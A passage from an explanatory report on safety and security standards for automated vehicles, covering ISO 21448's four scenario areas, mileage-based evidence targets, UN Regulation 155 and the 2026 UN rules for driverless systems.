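Most of these incidents did not require a broken part or a program that departed from its design. Engineers call protection against such hazards the safety of the intended functionality, and the international standard for it is ISO 21448, published in 2022. It covers hazards that arise because the design is inadequate for a situation, or because people misuse the system in a foreseeable way. It divides scenarios into four areas:

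| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: a single dark traffic light that the car treats as a four-way stop | Area 2: a flooded fast road, after the April 2026 incident |
| Unknown | Area 4: an odd object that nobody has tested but the car handles safely | Area 3: the effect of Waymo's new prediction software at school buses, before anyone noticed it |

Developers try to shrink both hazardous areas. For Area 2, they can change the design or restrict where the car operates, then test the known scenario again. They can't write a test for a particular scenario in Area 3 because they don't know what it is. To follow the standard, they instead need evidence that the remaining risk is acceptably low, which they can gather from long road tests, simulations with randomly varied conditions and a systematic search for weaknesses. They also need to keep monitoring the cars in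 service, so that newly discovered hazards move from Area 3 to Area 2.

The standard leaves developers to set and justify a numerical target. Suppose a company accepts at most one unknown hazardous event per 10 million miles. By the rule of three, it would need 30 million miles without such an event to show with 95% confidence that it meets this target. A new software release can undermine this evidence, as the school-bus case shows.

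ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats, which fall under ISO/SAE 21434. This division makes sense for a hacked computer but is awkward for an adversarial sticker, which exploits a weakness in perception without breaking into anything. Teams that work only from road-test statistics or look only for intrusions may overlook the sticker.

### UN rules on security and automated driving

UN Regulation 155 has been in force since 2021, and the European Union has applied it to all new cars since July 2024. It requires manufacturers to run a cybersecurity management system, assess the risks to each type of vehicle, test their protections, monitor attacks and report to the authorities at least once a year. Its list of example threats includes false satellite-positioning messages. It doesn't prescribe a test with stickers, projected images or laser pulses, so whether a vehicle is tested against them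 depends largely on whether the manufacturer and the approving authority treat them as risks. The United States does not apply the regulation.

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules consist of a UN Regulation for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals and a Global Technical Regulation, which countries such as the United States would have to put into their own law.

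ERTICO (2026), a European transport partnership, gave late July 2026 as the date of entry into force. That seems too early for the UN Regulation, because countries normally have six months to object before such a regulation takes effect. Early 2027 is more likely.

According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the technical regulation requires a safety management system and tests in simulation, on tracks and on roads. Manufacturers must also present a safety case, a documented argument that the system can perform the whole driving task safely, and report on the system's performance after deployment. The accompanying guidance covers normal, critical and failure situations. An attack on a sensor could count as a critical situation, but the GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summary of the guidance mentions no specific test for such an attack.
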